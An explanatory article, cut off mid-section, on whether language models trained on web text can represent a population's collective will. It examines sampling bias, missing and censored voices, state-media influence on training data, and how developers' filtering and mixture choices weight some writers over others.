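# Can an AI model trained on the web represent the collective will of a population?

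## What does it mean to say that an AI model represents a population's will?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the web. People wrote this material for other purposes, as news reports, forum arguments, product reviews, sermons and complaints. Because so many people contributed, some have hoped that a powerful enough model could be used to find out what a whole population thinks, or even what it wants done.

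The population is the set of people whose views are at issue, such as the residents of a town, the adults of a country or everyone alive. Nobody can check whether a model represents a population without first specifying who is in it.

### Versions of the idea

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a well-known version of this idea at the TED conference in April 2025. His interviewer, Chris Anderson, asked whether he would attend a small summit of ethicists and technologists to agree on safety limits for AI. Altman replied, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that he was much more interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted as a whole. He said AI "can talk to everybody on earth" and so could learn their "collective value preference". He pointed to OpenAI's image generator, where the company had relaxed its limits after concluding that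 insiders had misjudged what users wanted.

Anderson objected that large crowds have a long record of unintended consequences, and that people in them don't necessarily see what their next step will lead to. Altman answered that a hundred people in a room have the same record, and that an AI could show each user other people's perspectives before the user chose. Neither man remarked that the population had shifted from everybody on earth to OpenAI's users, who numbered about 500 million a week by the figure Altman gave on stage.

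Altman had described a similar scheme in November 2024, as a thought experiment. According to *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’* (Confino, 2024), he imagined an AI that talks with every person for a couple of hours about their values, then says that it cannot make everybody happy all the time. Developers would use what it learned to decide how AI systems should behave. Even with everyone's answers, the AI would still have to choose among them.

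Both of Altman's schemes depend on asking people what they want. A bolder claim is that people have already written so much that a model trained on their text can work out what they want without interviewing them.

Before large language models existed, the Japanese philosopher Hiroki Azuma proposed something close to this in *General Will 2.0*, using the traces that people leave online, often without meaning to. The title comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who distinguished the will of all, which is the sum of everyone's private wills, from the general will, which belongs to the community as a body. According to *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility* (Teraoka, 2017), Azuma reads Rousseau as holding that the general will emerges most accurately when citizens do not confer with one another. If so, a database could hold it, and Azuma thought that Google was already compiling one. Politicians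 and citizens would still deliberate in his scheme, but within limits set by the record of people's desires.

In 2022, the Danish artist collective Computer Lars and the non-profit MindFuture Foundation tried a text-based version, partly as art. They founded the Synthetic Party and took its policies from a chatbot, Leader Lars. VICE's *This Danish Political Party Is Led by an AI* reports that the founders programmed the chatbot on the policies of Danish fringe parties since 1970 and wanted it to represent the 20 percent of Danes who do not vote. Hearing (2022) describes it as embodying the values of that fifth of the country. The party's platform included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than double the average Danish salary.

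People keen enough on politics to found parties and seek seats wrote those party programmes, while the chatbot was supposed to represent people who stay at home on election day. VICE mentions no check that the two groups agree about anything. The party's creator, Asker Staunæs, told VICE that in one way everybody participates in such models through the data they have put on the internet, but that today's systems do not encourage people to participate more actively by taking control of their data.

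### How a language model is made

Developers first use software to copy billions of web pages, discard duplicates, spam and pages that fail quality tests, and add books, code and other material in proportions they choose. The software then splits all this text into tokens, each a word or part of a word.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Given the words "The council should build the new", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, perhaps 0.30 to "road" and 0.01 to "prison". The training software then computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. Using natural logarithms, the error is about 1.2 if the writer put "road" and about 4.6 if the writer put "prison". The software slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the error on this passage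 would be smaller next time, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

The error depends only on the text, not on how many people share the writer's view or whether the writer meant it. But clues about the writer help to predict what comes next, so a model learns that a haulage firm and a cycling club tend to write differently about roads. *Out of One, Many* (2022) used this in a method it called silicon sampling, in which researchers describe a person and have the model answer a survey as that person would. The paper argued that a model contains many biases, one for each sort of person in its training text, and that this method can draw them out.

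Others are less hopeful about the same training. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares a model to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's *das Man*, the anonymous "they" in "they say", and finds that models overestimate how common a group's main opinion is. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) likewise warns that models tend to amplify the more frequent patterns in their data.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If someone types in a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers. They also use preference learning, in which people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a score to those choices and train the model to produce answers that score highly. Many developers also write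 rules of conduct and train the model to follow them. Far fewer people write the examples, make the comparisons and draft the rules than wrote the web, and they are mostly trying to make the assistant helpful and safe rather than to preserve the distribution of public opinion.

When a member of the public asks the assistant whether the council should build the road, the model again computes probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Each reply is therefore one of many that the model could have produced, and asking again may produce a different one.

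### Opinion, preference and will

Suppose lorries clog the high street of a small town and the council is considering a bypass across some meadows. A resident who believes the bypass would take most of the lorries away has an opinion. If she ranks the bypass first, a lorry ban second and no change last, she has a preference. A will is a settled decision about what to do, such as a decision to build the bypass.

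What a resident believes, prefers and decides to support can easily differ. She may believe that a proposed road would work and still rank it last, because she walks her dog in the meadows. Or she may rank it first but decline to support it until she has seen the cost. The difference between preferences and will is greater for a town. Its collective will is what the town as a body wants done, and a complete list of what each resident wants doesn't settle that. Towns normally settle it by an act such as a referendum or a council vote.

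Web text probably contains many opinions about the road but far fewer preferences, since few people rank every option. Decisions will appear in it mainly as reports of what somebody has already decided.

Ohya, a philosopher of law at Keio University, argues that records of behaviour have a related gap, because people can choose only among things that already exist, while politics has to deal with things that do not. Many citizens of European countries opposed abolishing the death penalty at the time, but citizens there now take its absence for granted. Ohya grants that questionnaires mislead, since fast-food customers ask for healthy products that nobody then buys. He also grants that when a city is deciding whether to build a bridge, simulations based on car navigation data could be more accurate than leaving the question to politicians. But a forecast of how many people would drive across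 the bridge would not settle whether residents want their city to become a place where people drive more. They may not have considered that question yet.

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) also draws on Rousseau but goes further. It argues that people actively help create a general will and don't only supply data for it, and that a collective decision gets its legitimacy when individuals commit themselves to it afresh, including those who at first wanted something else. If that is right, a town's will cannot be found in its residents' old posts, because they have not yet made the commitment that helps make it their will. A good enough model might predict that commitment, but the residents would still have to make it, just as a person who is correctly predicted to sign a petition still has to sign it.

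### Accuracy, aggregation and authority

The statement that a model represents a population's will bundles together three claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

- **Accuracy:** the model's answers match the spread of opinion in the population.
- **Aggregation:** the model turns that spread into one position.
- **Authority:** the model may speak or act for the population.

Suppose 40 percent of the town's adults put the road first, 35 percent the lorry ban, and 25 percent no change. An accurate model would reproduce those shares. It might answer as many individual residents in turn, with someone adding up the answers (emulation), or it might state the shares directly (estimation). Researchers test whether models succeed by comparing their answers with surveys, and the results so far are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a match that varies between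 questions and settings, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples simulated with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

Even perfect accuracy about residents' opinions would not settle what the town wants, because the answer also depends on how those opinions are counted. Suppose that everyone who put "no change" first prefers the lorry ban to the road. The road wins if the rule is to pick the option with the most first choices, but the ban wins a straight contest between the two by 60 percent to 40. An assistant's default answer, the one it gives when nobody has told it to speak as anyone in particular, may recommend a single option without anybody having chosen a counting rule.

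So the evidence on aggregation is mostly argument about rules. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it. They compare existing procedures to show how much each assumes. An opinion poll treats a random sample as a small copy of the population. Pol.is, an online platform for collecting and voting on statements, identifies statements that win support from people who otherwise have little in common. In the example, a poll would show the road in the lead, while Pol.is might pick out "get the lorries off the high street", a statement that nearly everyone could accept but that does not tell the council what to build.

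Having the authority to speak for people is different from knowing their views accurately. A councillor who misjudges what her constituents think still casts a valid vote because they elected her, and measuring their views exactly would not give a pollster a vote. Measurement can weaken a model's case for speaking on the town's behalf, since a model that gets the residents wrong has little to recommend it, but it is hard to see how measurement alone could establish that case. Doing so requires a view about what entitles anyone to speak for others, and theories of political representation disagree about that.

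Revel and Pénigaud illustrate the worry with "Franchise", a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov. In their retelling, a supercomputer called Multivac takes in everything humanity has ever produced, interviews a single "voter of the year", and then decides who will run the country. Even if Multivac always picked the person the voters would have picked, the citizens would no longer have chosen their government. Revel and Pénigaud propose that people use AI summaries of public opinion as a compass, to help them see where they stand, but warn against making the output binding.

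### Why the idea appeals

The tools democracies use to find out what people want have serious faults. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes political polling as increasingly costly and exposed to bias, because more people decline to respond and pollsters struggle to reach some groups. People also tire of long questionnaires, whereas a model can answer thousands of questions at trivial cost. This would help small towns and minor candidates who cannot afford a poll. But Gong and colleagues needed a large survey of Americans to measure their model's accuracy, and if models replaced polls, nobody could run that check on new questions.

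Elections reach more people but collect very little from each. A vote between two candidates records at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it has to cover everything in both programmes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, calls these programmes bundles and studies preferences between the individual policies in them, using an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw random pairs drawn from 67 policies of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and chose the policy they preferred in each pair. There are 2,211 possible pairs, too many to expect any volunteer to judge them all. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on some of the choices and had them predict others. The models' predictions were generally better than those made by assuming that left-wing volunteers always favour Lula's proposals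 and right-wing volunteers always favour Bolsonaro's.

That is decent evidence that people hold preferences that ballots don't record, and that a model can recover some of them. But these models learned from people's answers to direct questions about the policies being considered. The result supports asking some people and predicting the answers of the rest, but it doesn't show how well a model could predict them from web text alone.

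Web text contains people's reasons, which polls mostly lack. A pollster chooses the question and offers a few fixed answers. A resident who writes three angry paragraphs about the lorries may mention her son's asthma, the shop she is afraid of losing, and the one condition on which she would put up with the road. People also write like this about many matters that no pollster has raised. The fast-food customers may have been trying to impress their interviewer. People writing online have no interviewer, although those who post in public still have readers to think about. Teraoka sees another advantage in Azuma's database, which is that it includes people who have no interest in politics and would never come to a meeting. It can include them only if they have left some trace online.

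## Whose words are on the web, and whose are missing?

A pollster who wants to know what a country's adults think tries to give each of them a known chance of selection, so that a thousand people's answers can represent those of millions. Web text is also a sample of what people think, but people enter it by writing rather than by being selected, and some write a hundred thousand words while others write none. The web also contains a lot of text that no member of the public wrote as an opinion, such as press releases, government news and machine-generated text.

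Researchers mostly study the web through Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages and gives the archive away. Each monthly release contains roughly two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Developers filter and weight this material before they train on it, but they can only choose from what the archive contains.

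### People who are offline, and people who only read

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. The roughly 2 billion who remain offline differ from the rest in ways that probably affect their politics. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports that internet use is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones, and 82 percent in towns and cities and 63 percent in the countryside. The gap between the sexes is smaller, with 79 percent of men and 74 percent of women online.

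Few people are offline for lack of a signal. Bika (2026), in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*, notes that 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. So at least seven in eight of those offline could connect if they had the money, the device, the skills or the wish to. How much their absence matters depends on the population being represented. It excludes few adults in a rich country, but about a quarter of everyone alive.

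Training text also includes pages from years when far fewer people were online. It can still include an opinion posted in 2013, even if the person who wrote it has since changed their mind or died.

Not everyone who is online writes, either. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of that group's tweets, and in 2024 that the most active quarter on TikTok posted 98 percent of the public videos. Each figure covers one platform in one country, but such an uneven pattern matters in training because a model's error adds up over tokens. A resident who writes forty comments about the bypass has forty times the influence of one who writes a single comment of the same length, and a resident who reads them all without replying has none.

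In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025), an American media scholar who has blogged for about twenty years, examines his own share of C4, a widely used English dataset from Common Crawl. An analysis found that about 400,000 of C4's roughly 156 billion tokens came from his blog. If the world's roughly 1.5 billion English speakers had contributed equally, each would have about a hundred tokens, so Zuckerman has about four thousand people's share. His blog still ranks only 42,458th among C4's sources, while Wikipedia ranks second and the *New York Times* fourth.

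The people who write on the largest open sites are unrepresentative of the public too. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), an early critique of large language models, cited surveys in which women and girls made up 8.8 to 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors. It also cited a 2016 Pew survey in which 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. The Reddit figures are old, and they count users rather than posts. Wikipedia asks contributors to keep their opinions out of articles, so the skew there probably affects which subjects are covered, and at what length, more than the views expressed.

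### Languages

In recent years, somewhat over 40 percent of the pages in Common Crawl have been in English, according to its tables. Fewer than one person in five worldwide speaks English, and about one in twenty grew up speaking it. Hindi has around 600 million speakers but accounts for about 0.2 percent of the pages.

Counts of whole websites show a similar imbalance. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 percent of sites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0 and German at 5.9, although Spanish has roughly five times as many native speakers as German. These shares are less precise than they look. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, reports that 15 percent of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, so a count that assigns each site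 one language misses an average of four on every multilingual site.

Some languages have almost no text on the web. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each supply less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion figure is rough because the tally has speaker counts for only seven of the 122.

Native speakers of a small language may well write online in a bigger one, as many Indians do in English, so counting web text by language overstates how many people are missing. But people who write in a second language are more likely to have a degree and an office job than those who can't, and a model trained on English text to represent Indian opinion will mostly reflect the views of those who can write in English.

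Common Crawl is trying to collect more pages in underrepresented languages. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, says the foundation has kept working on support for these languages and on language identification. This will help where the crawler has missed or mislabelled existing pages, but not where nobody has written any. Page counts can hide that lack of writing, because programs can produce pages too. Zuckerman points out that nine of the ten largest Wikipedias are in European languages. The exception is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and a Swedish user's program produced most of its articles, including many about French towns.

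### What people never write down

Even people who post constantly speak more than they write. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, Schneier and Palmer (2026) argue that models have minimal access to unscripted conversation, which is the vast majority of speech. Films and television supply some spoken language, but it is scripted, and police dramas alone fill a quarter of American prime time. At least one start-up offers to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but Schneier and Palmer expect privacy objections to keep such schemes small.

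Ancient Rome illustrates the danger of treating surviving texts as a poll of the population. Cicero wrote 10 percent of all surviving Latin, and his work contains 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". By those figures, he used the word about 21 times as often per page as the other writers whose work survives. A historian who treated these texts as a poll would badly overestimate how much Romans cared about the republic.

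People are harsher online than face to face, and a quarrel in a comment thread stays there for years. If two neighbours quarrel online and make up in person the next day, no crawler collects the reconciliation. Schneier and Palmer don't measure how far spoken opinions differ from written ones, so the size of the distortion is unknown. It is probably small for a question like whether lorries are noisy, and larger for questions on which people soften or bargain in person, which is how a town might find something it can agree on.

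Private messages are also missing, since a crawler copies only public pages. People will share some opinions with a friend or on a secret ballot but won't post them under their own name. Young children are nearly absent, though people aged 14 and under are about a quarter of everyone alive. Most large platforms bar children under 13, so the web holds far more about schools from parents than from pupils. More than 700 million adults cannot read or write.

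All of these people appear on the web to some extent. Journalists interview farmers, aid workers write reports on villages, and charities publish children's drawings and letters. But someone else chooses the questions and the quotations. Zuckerman describes a Kashmiri colleague who asks ChatGPT for story openings. It writes good ones about a young man in London or Paris. When the story is set in Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, it supplies generic details of a poor country that would satisfy an American reader but no Kashmiri. Such gaps are harder to notice in a fluent answer than in an archive.

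### Censorship and state media

Some of these gaps come from poverty, habit and technology, but governments create others on purpose. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, calls this the authoritarian data problem. States delete posts, ban accounts and frighten people into silence, while publishing a great deal themselves. Yang reports that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a model that learns Chinese from the web must learn much of it from text that has passed through censorship.

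Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, tested the effect of censorship on an earlier kind of language software. China has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia completely since 2015. Mainland readers use Baidu Baike instead. Its staff review edits before publication, and contributors must register their real names. On sensitive subjects, its rules allow only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 protests that ended in the Tiananmen Square killings, the site returned an error.

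Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings from the two encyclopedias. A word embedding is a list of numbers for each word, 300 in this case, which software computes from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Yang and Roberts took groups of words for ideas such as elections and freedom, and measured whether each group was closer to words like "stability" or words like "chaos". The associations for democracy, collective action and events in Chinese history differed significantly between the two encyclopedias. They then trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative, using the same training headlines and changing only the embeddings. The programs' classifications differed significantly for headlines that mentioned elections or the Communist Party.

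That is good evidence that the choice of source affects the finished program. It is weaker evidence about the effect of censorship alone, because Baidu Baike was also 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia and had different contributors. But censorship helped produce those differences too. Yang and Roberts cite research finding that after an earlier block of Chinese Wikipedia, in 2005, even people outside mainland China wrote less for it, apparently because they had lost so many readers.

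Waight, Yang and colleagues tested modern models in a larger project of six studies, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They first searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for five-word sequences that matched news the state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was 24 percent. In the second study, they gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed these correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they did ordinary web phrases.

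Neither result shows that the text changes what a model says about politics. To test this, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining on state media. Nearly 80 percent of the time, after as few as 6,400 documents, it answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did. State-scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), so the change did not come merely from training on more Chinese.

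Documents added at the end of training may affect a model more than the same documents scattered through trillions of tokens, so the remaining studies tested commercial models. Nine raters compared answers to the same questions without knowing which language each came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of comparisons with English. Across 37 countries, models answering in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this last result is only a correlation. Messing, a co-author, has since reported on his solomonmg site that newer models tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is strongly favourable in both languages, which could result from either web text or its Chinese developer's later training.

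State media can have so much influence even though readers mostly ignore it, partly because other sources copy its text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified state media by web address in FineWeb-2, another open dataset, and found that it supplied only 0.2 percent of Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues matched the wording instead and found eight times that share. The datasets and definitions differ, but text matching also catches newspapers, apps and ordinary pages that repeat official text. Filtering out government sites would leave those copies in.

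In smaller languages, the state's own sites can supply a large share of pages. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China, and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. The government controls the editorial line for most of those pages. But a high share doesn't always mean propaganda. State media supply 6.8 percent of Māori pages and 6.4 percent of Scottish Gaelic pages, all from editorially independent broadcasters. The problem in those two languages is that a few newsrooms write a large part of a model's training text.

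Foreign propaganda operations have had mixed success in getting their text into web archives and AI models. The Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin sites that use AI to publish in bulk, had 37 English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models but could not test that, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of them. The model could recite almost word for word an article on supposed American biolabs in Ukraine from the Russian state broadcaster RT. DFRLab found no sign that it had learned from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Common Crawl captured mostly empty pages from a Chinese operation's sites, because their text loads only in a browser.

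A defender of web text could fairly reply that many people in China do support their government, so a model that answers warmly in Chinese may be accurate. The studies above don't refute this. They show where the warmth can come from, but not what people would say if they felt safe. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) investigated this with a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can identify their answer to the sensitive one. Support for the Communist Party was over 90 percent when they asked directly and between 50 and 70 percent with the list. On that evidence, the party has majority support but the public record exaggerates it, as one would expect if the web contained both sincere and frightened writers. Readers can't tell from the text which writers are sincere. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual European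 model, makes the same point about Russia, attributing the uniformity of Russian web text on some topics to "legal suppression of the alternatives".

### Publishers who leave and machines that write

Many publishers also try to keep their text from AI developers, using a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that, within about a year, such restrictions came to cover at least 5 percent of the tokens in C4 and at least 28 percent of those from its most important sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for around a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. It is uncertain how much text developers lose, because crawlers can ignore robots.txt and some publishers sell their text to developers directly.

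Li and colleagues show how the balance changes when publishers leave. Among English state-media pages in FineWeb, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, mostly because independent public broadcasters declined. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages over the same period. These shares imply that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all pages, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22 percent to little more than 0.01. Most of the final jump in the controlled share came after mid-2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers opting out. The labels for government control are imperfect because they apply each outlet's 2025 status to every earlier year. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

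The Pravda network is open to crawlers instead of opting out. DFRLab found that its robots.txt file and directory of pages make it easy for them to copy the whole site.

AI writes more of the web each year, though nobody knows how much. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new articles, a share that had stayed roughly level since late 2024. In the firm's own check, the detector wrongly flagged about 4 percent of human-written articles as AI-written. The estimate leaves out forum posts and comments, and it includes pages that hardly anyone may read.

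Whether machine-written text is a loss depends on who is behind it. If a resident asks a chatbot to tidy up her complaint about lorries, the result still expresses her opinion. A marketing site that generates ten thousand articles about road haulage adds no one's opinion, yet a detector may flag both. Schneier and Palmer warn of a feedback loop in which models increasingly learn from other models' writing. A more immediate problem for anyone trying to read a population's views from the web is that the number of pages is now a poor guide to the number of people behind them.

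### Does sheer size make up for this?

Even trillions of tokens won't necessarily drown out such quirks, because a very large sample can still be skewed. The standard example is a 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine. Before that year's presidential election, it mailed about ten million ballots, largely to names from telephone directories and car registrations. About 2.4 million people sent them back. The returned ballots gave Franklin Roosevelt 41 percent and put his opponent, Alf Landon, well ahead. Roosevelt won with 61 percent. George Gallup predicted the winner correctly with a sample of roughly 50,000.

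A random sample of 2.4 million would have been within about a tenth of a percentage point of the true result. The *Digest* missed by twenty points because phone and car owners were richer than other voters, and because Landon's supporters were more likely to reply. Squire (1988), using a 1937 survey that asked people about the poll, concluded that both problems contributed, and that Roosevelt would have led if everyone who received a ballot had returned it. The web has the same two problems, since some people are not online and most who are don't post.

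Collecting more posts reduces only random error. Suppose the town is evenly split on the bypass and supporters are twice as likely to post as opponents. About two-thirds of the posts will then be in favour. With 300 posts, an analyst would estimate support at 67 percent, give or take five points. With three million, the margin would shrink to a twentieth of a point, and the analyst would be much more confident in an estimate that was still 17 points too high.

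The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) worked out how little selection it takes:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, σ is the spread of opinion and ρ is the correlation between holding an opinion and answering. If 2.3 million of 230 million American adults answer an evenly split question and ρ is only 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people.

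### Could developers reweight the rare voices?

A better reply is that, even if all this is true, few groups are completely silent. If old people in villages write little, what they do write can be given more weight. Pollsters often do this, and it can make some very bad samples more useful. Lohr and Brick (2017) reanalyzed the *Literary Digest*'s 1936 poll, which had asked respondents how they voted in 1932. Weighting the ballots to match the actual 1932 result would have predicted a Roosevelt victory, although the error would still have been very large.

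The best evidence that statistical adjustment can correct for an unrepresentative sample is a poll that Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) ran on the Xbox before the 2012 American election. Of the respondents, 93 percent were men and 65 percent were under 30. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, past vote and other traits, their forecasts were about as good as those of leading poll analysts.

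A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose people who live on the high street are half of the town but write only 100 of 1,000 posts about the bypass. Of their posts, 80 percent are in favour, compared with 30 percent of everyone else's. Unweighted support is 35 percent. Weighting each high-street post by 5 and each other post by about 0.56 raises support to 55 percent.

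That figure is right only if the high-street residents who post think like those who don't. If only the angriest post, and actual support on the high street is 50 percent, then support in the whole town is 40 percent, assuming the other posts are typical of their authors' neighbours. The weighted estimate is then fifteen points too high, while the unweighted one was five points too low. Weighting also makes an estimate noisier because it relies heavily on a few posts, so the 1,000 weighted posts are about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

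The Xbox players told the researchers their age, sex and past vote, but most web pages don't give this information about their writers. A model can infer some of it from style and subject. Silicon sampling, which prompts a model with descriptions of respondents, is in effect an attempt to reweight after training, but researchers still need a survey to check the result.

So reweighting is most promising when a group writes a little, fairly freely, and a census or survey can show how large it is and roughly what its members think. Old people in a rich democracy probably meet these conditions, but Uyghur speakers do not. Giving Uyghur pages more weight would also give more weight to the state outlets that publish many of them, and filtering those out would still leave writers who know what they must not say. Reweighting cannot recover the entry that Baidu Baike rejected, because there is no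 text to weight. A model could guess at its contents from Chinese-language pages written in Taiwan or abroad, but their writers have lived under other governments, many of them all their lives.

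## How do developers' data choices weight some people's words over others'?

Developers already reweight web text before training on it, but to make a model more capable, not to make the text resemble a population. Many commercial developers don't publish even the size of their training data, according to *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, describes each step between the crawl and the finished training text in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on the models of that name. Other open projects use largely the same kinds of sources, so these steps are a reasonable guide to common practice, although most commercial models cover many more languages.

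### From crawl to training text

The Olmo 3 developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. Their software dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and pornography, then removed documents that were very short, very long, full of symbols, or repetitive. A classifier estimated the language of each remaining document, and the software kept only those in English. These steps removed 84.6 percent of the documents.

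The language rule probably does most to limit whose views the model can learn. A resident who writes about the bypass only in Polish contributes nothing. Filters can also remove pages written in English. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. All the pages had already passed one test for English, but another language classifier, set to remove the lowest-scoring pages, was still 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages contained names of local people, places and products, which the software mistook for another language. Others had the same text in two languages.

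The Olmo 3 developers then removed duplicates. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others, and 23 percent of the rest were near copies. Removing copies makes sense when a crawler has visited the same page repeatedly. It also limits the influence of an official news story that hundreds of sites reprint word for word, though not of one that they paraphrase. But people sometimes copy a text because they agree with it. If 5,000 residents each post the same template letter against the bypass, the software keeps only one copy, while it can keep all 500 comments from a single resident who writes a different one each time.

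A quality classifier scored the remaining 9.7 billion documents. The developers had trained it to distinguish the writing they wanted from ordinary web pages. Their examples of good writing came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and from three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, much of which AI models had written. Documents that resemble a helpful explanation therefore tend to score well. An engineer's article on how bypasses divert traffic would probably score higher than a resident's furious paragraph about lorries, even though the paragraph reveals more about what the resident wants.

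The Olmo 3 developers next set the mixture weights, the shares of training tokens assigned to each source. They also set weights for 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology. To choose the weights, they trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. For each test, they fitted an equation that predicts a model's score from its mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The tests mainly covered science, medicine, mathematics and code, and none compared a model's answers with public opinion. The chosen mixture gave pages about science, mathematics and software far more than their natural share of the tokens.

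Finally, the developers repeated the highest-scoring documents within each topic and dropped the lowest. An example curve in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40 percent and uses the top 5 percent seven times. In the final mixture, the average token in the general web pool appears about 0.55 times and the average token in a special collection of mathematics pages about 4.5 times, so a typical word from the mathematics pages counts about eight times as much as one from the general web. About 3.2 billion general web pages contributed any text, or one for every eighty documents in the original crawl. Most of the other documents were copies, junk or in other languages, but the developers also left out about two-thirds of the English pages that remained after they removed duplicates.

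The developers then trained the model on 100 billion tokens in a shorter stage called midtraining. Common Crawl pages made up only about 22 percent of this stage's mixture, compared with 76 percent of the main one. More than half of the midtraining mixture was material the developers label synthetic, including question-and-answer text based on Reddit posts.

OpenAI used a simpler method for GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT. It sampled sources more often when it considered them higher quality (Brown and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). During training, the average token appeared 3.4 times if it came from Wikipedia, 2.9 times if it came from a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and 0.44 times if it came from filtered Common Crawl. Reddit users had not written most of the pages in that collection, but their votes gave the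 writers six to seven times the weight of writers in the filtered crawl. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite 2016 figures in which 43 percent of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19 percent conservative. They also examined a public replica of an earlier version of the collection and found that 1 percent of its sites supplied 75 percent of its documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top.

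Different training mixtures favour different groups of writers. The average Wikipedia token appears only about 0.7 times in the Olmo 3 mixture, so Wikipedia's editors have lost most of the advantage they had in GPT-3. People who write about mathematics have gained an advantage.

### Whose writing gets through

GPT-3's developers also used a quality classifier, which they trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful for this because their writers are close in age and cover similar topics, while census data can describe the area around each school.

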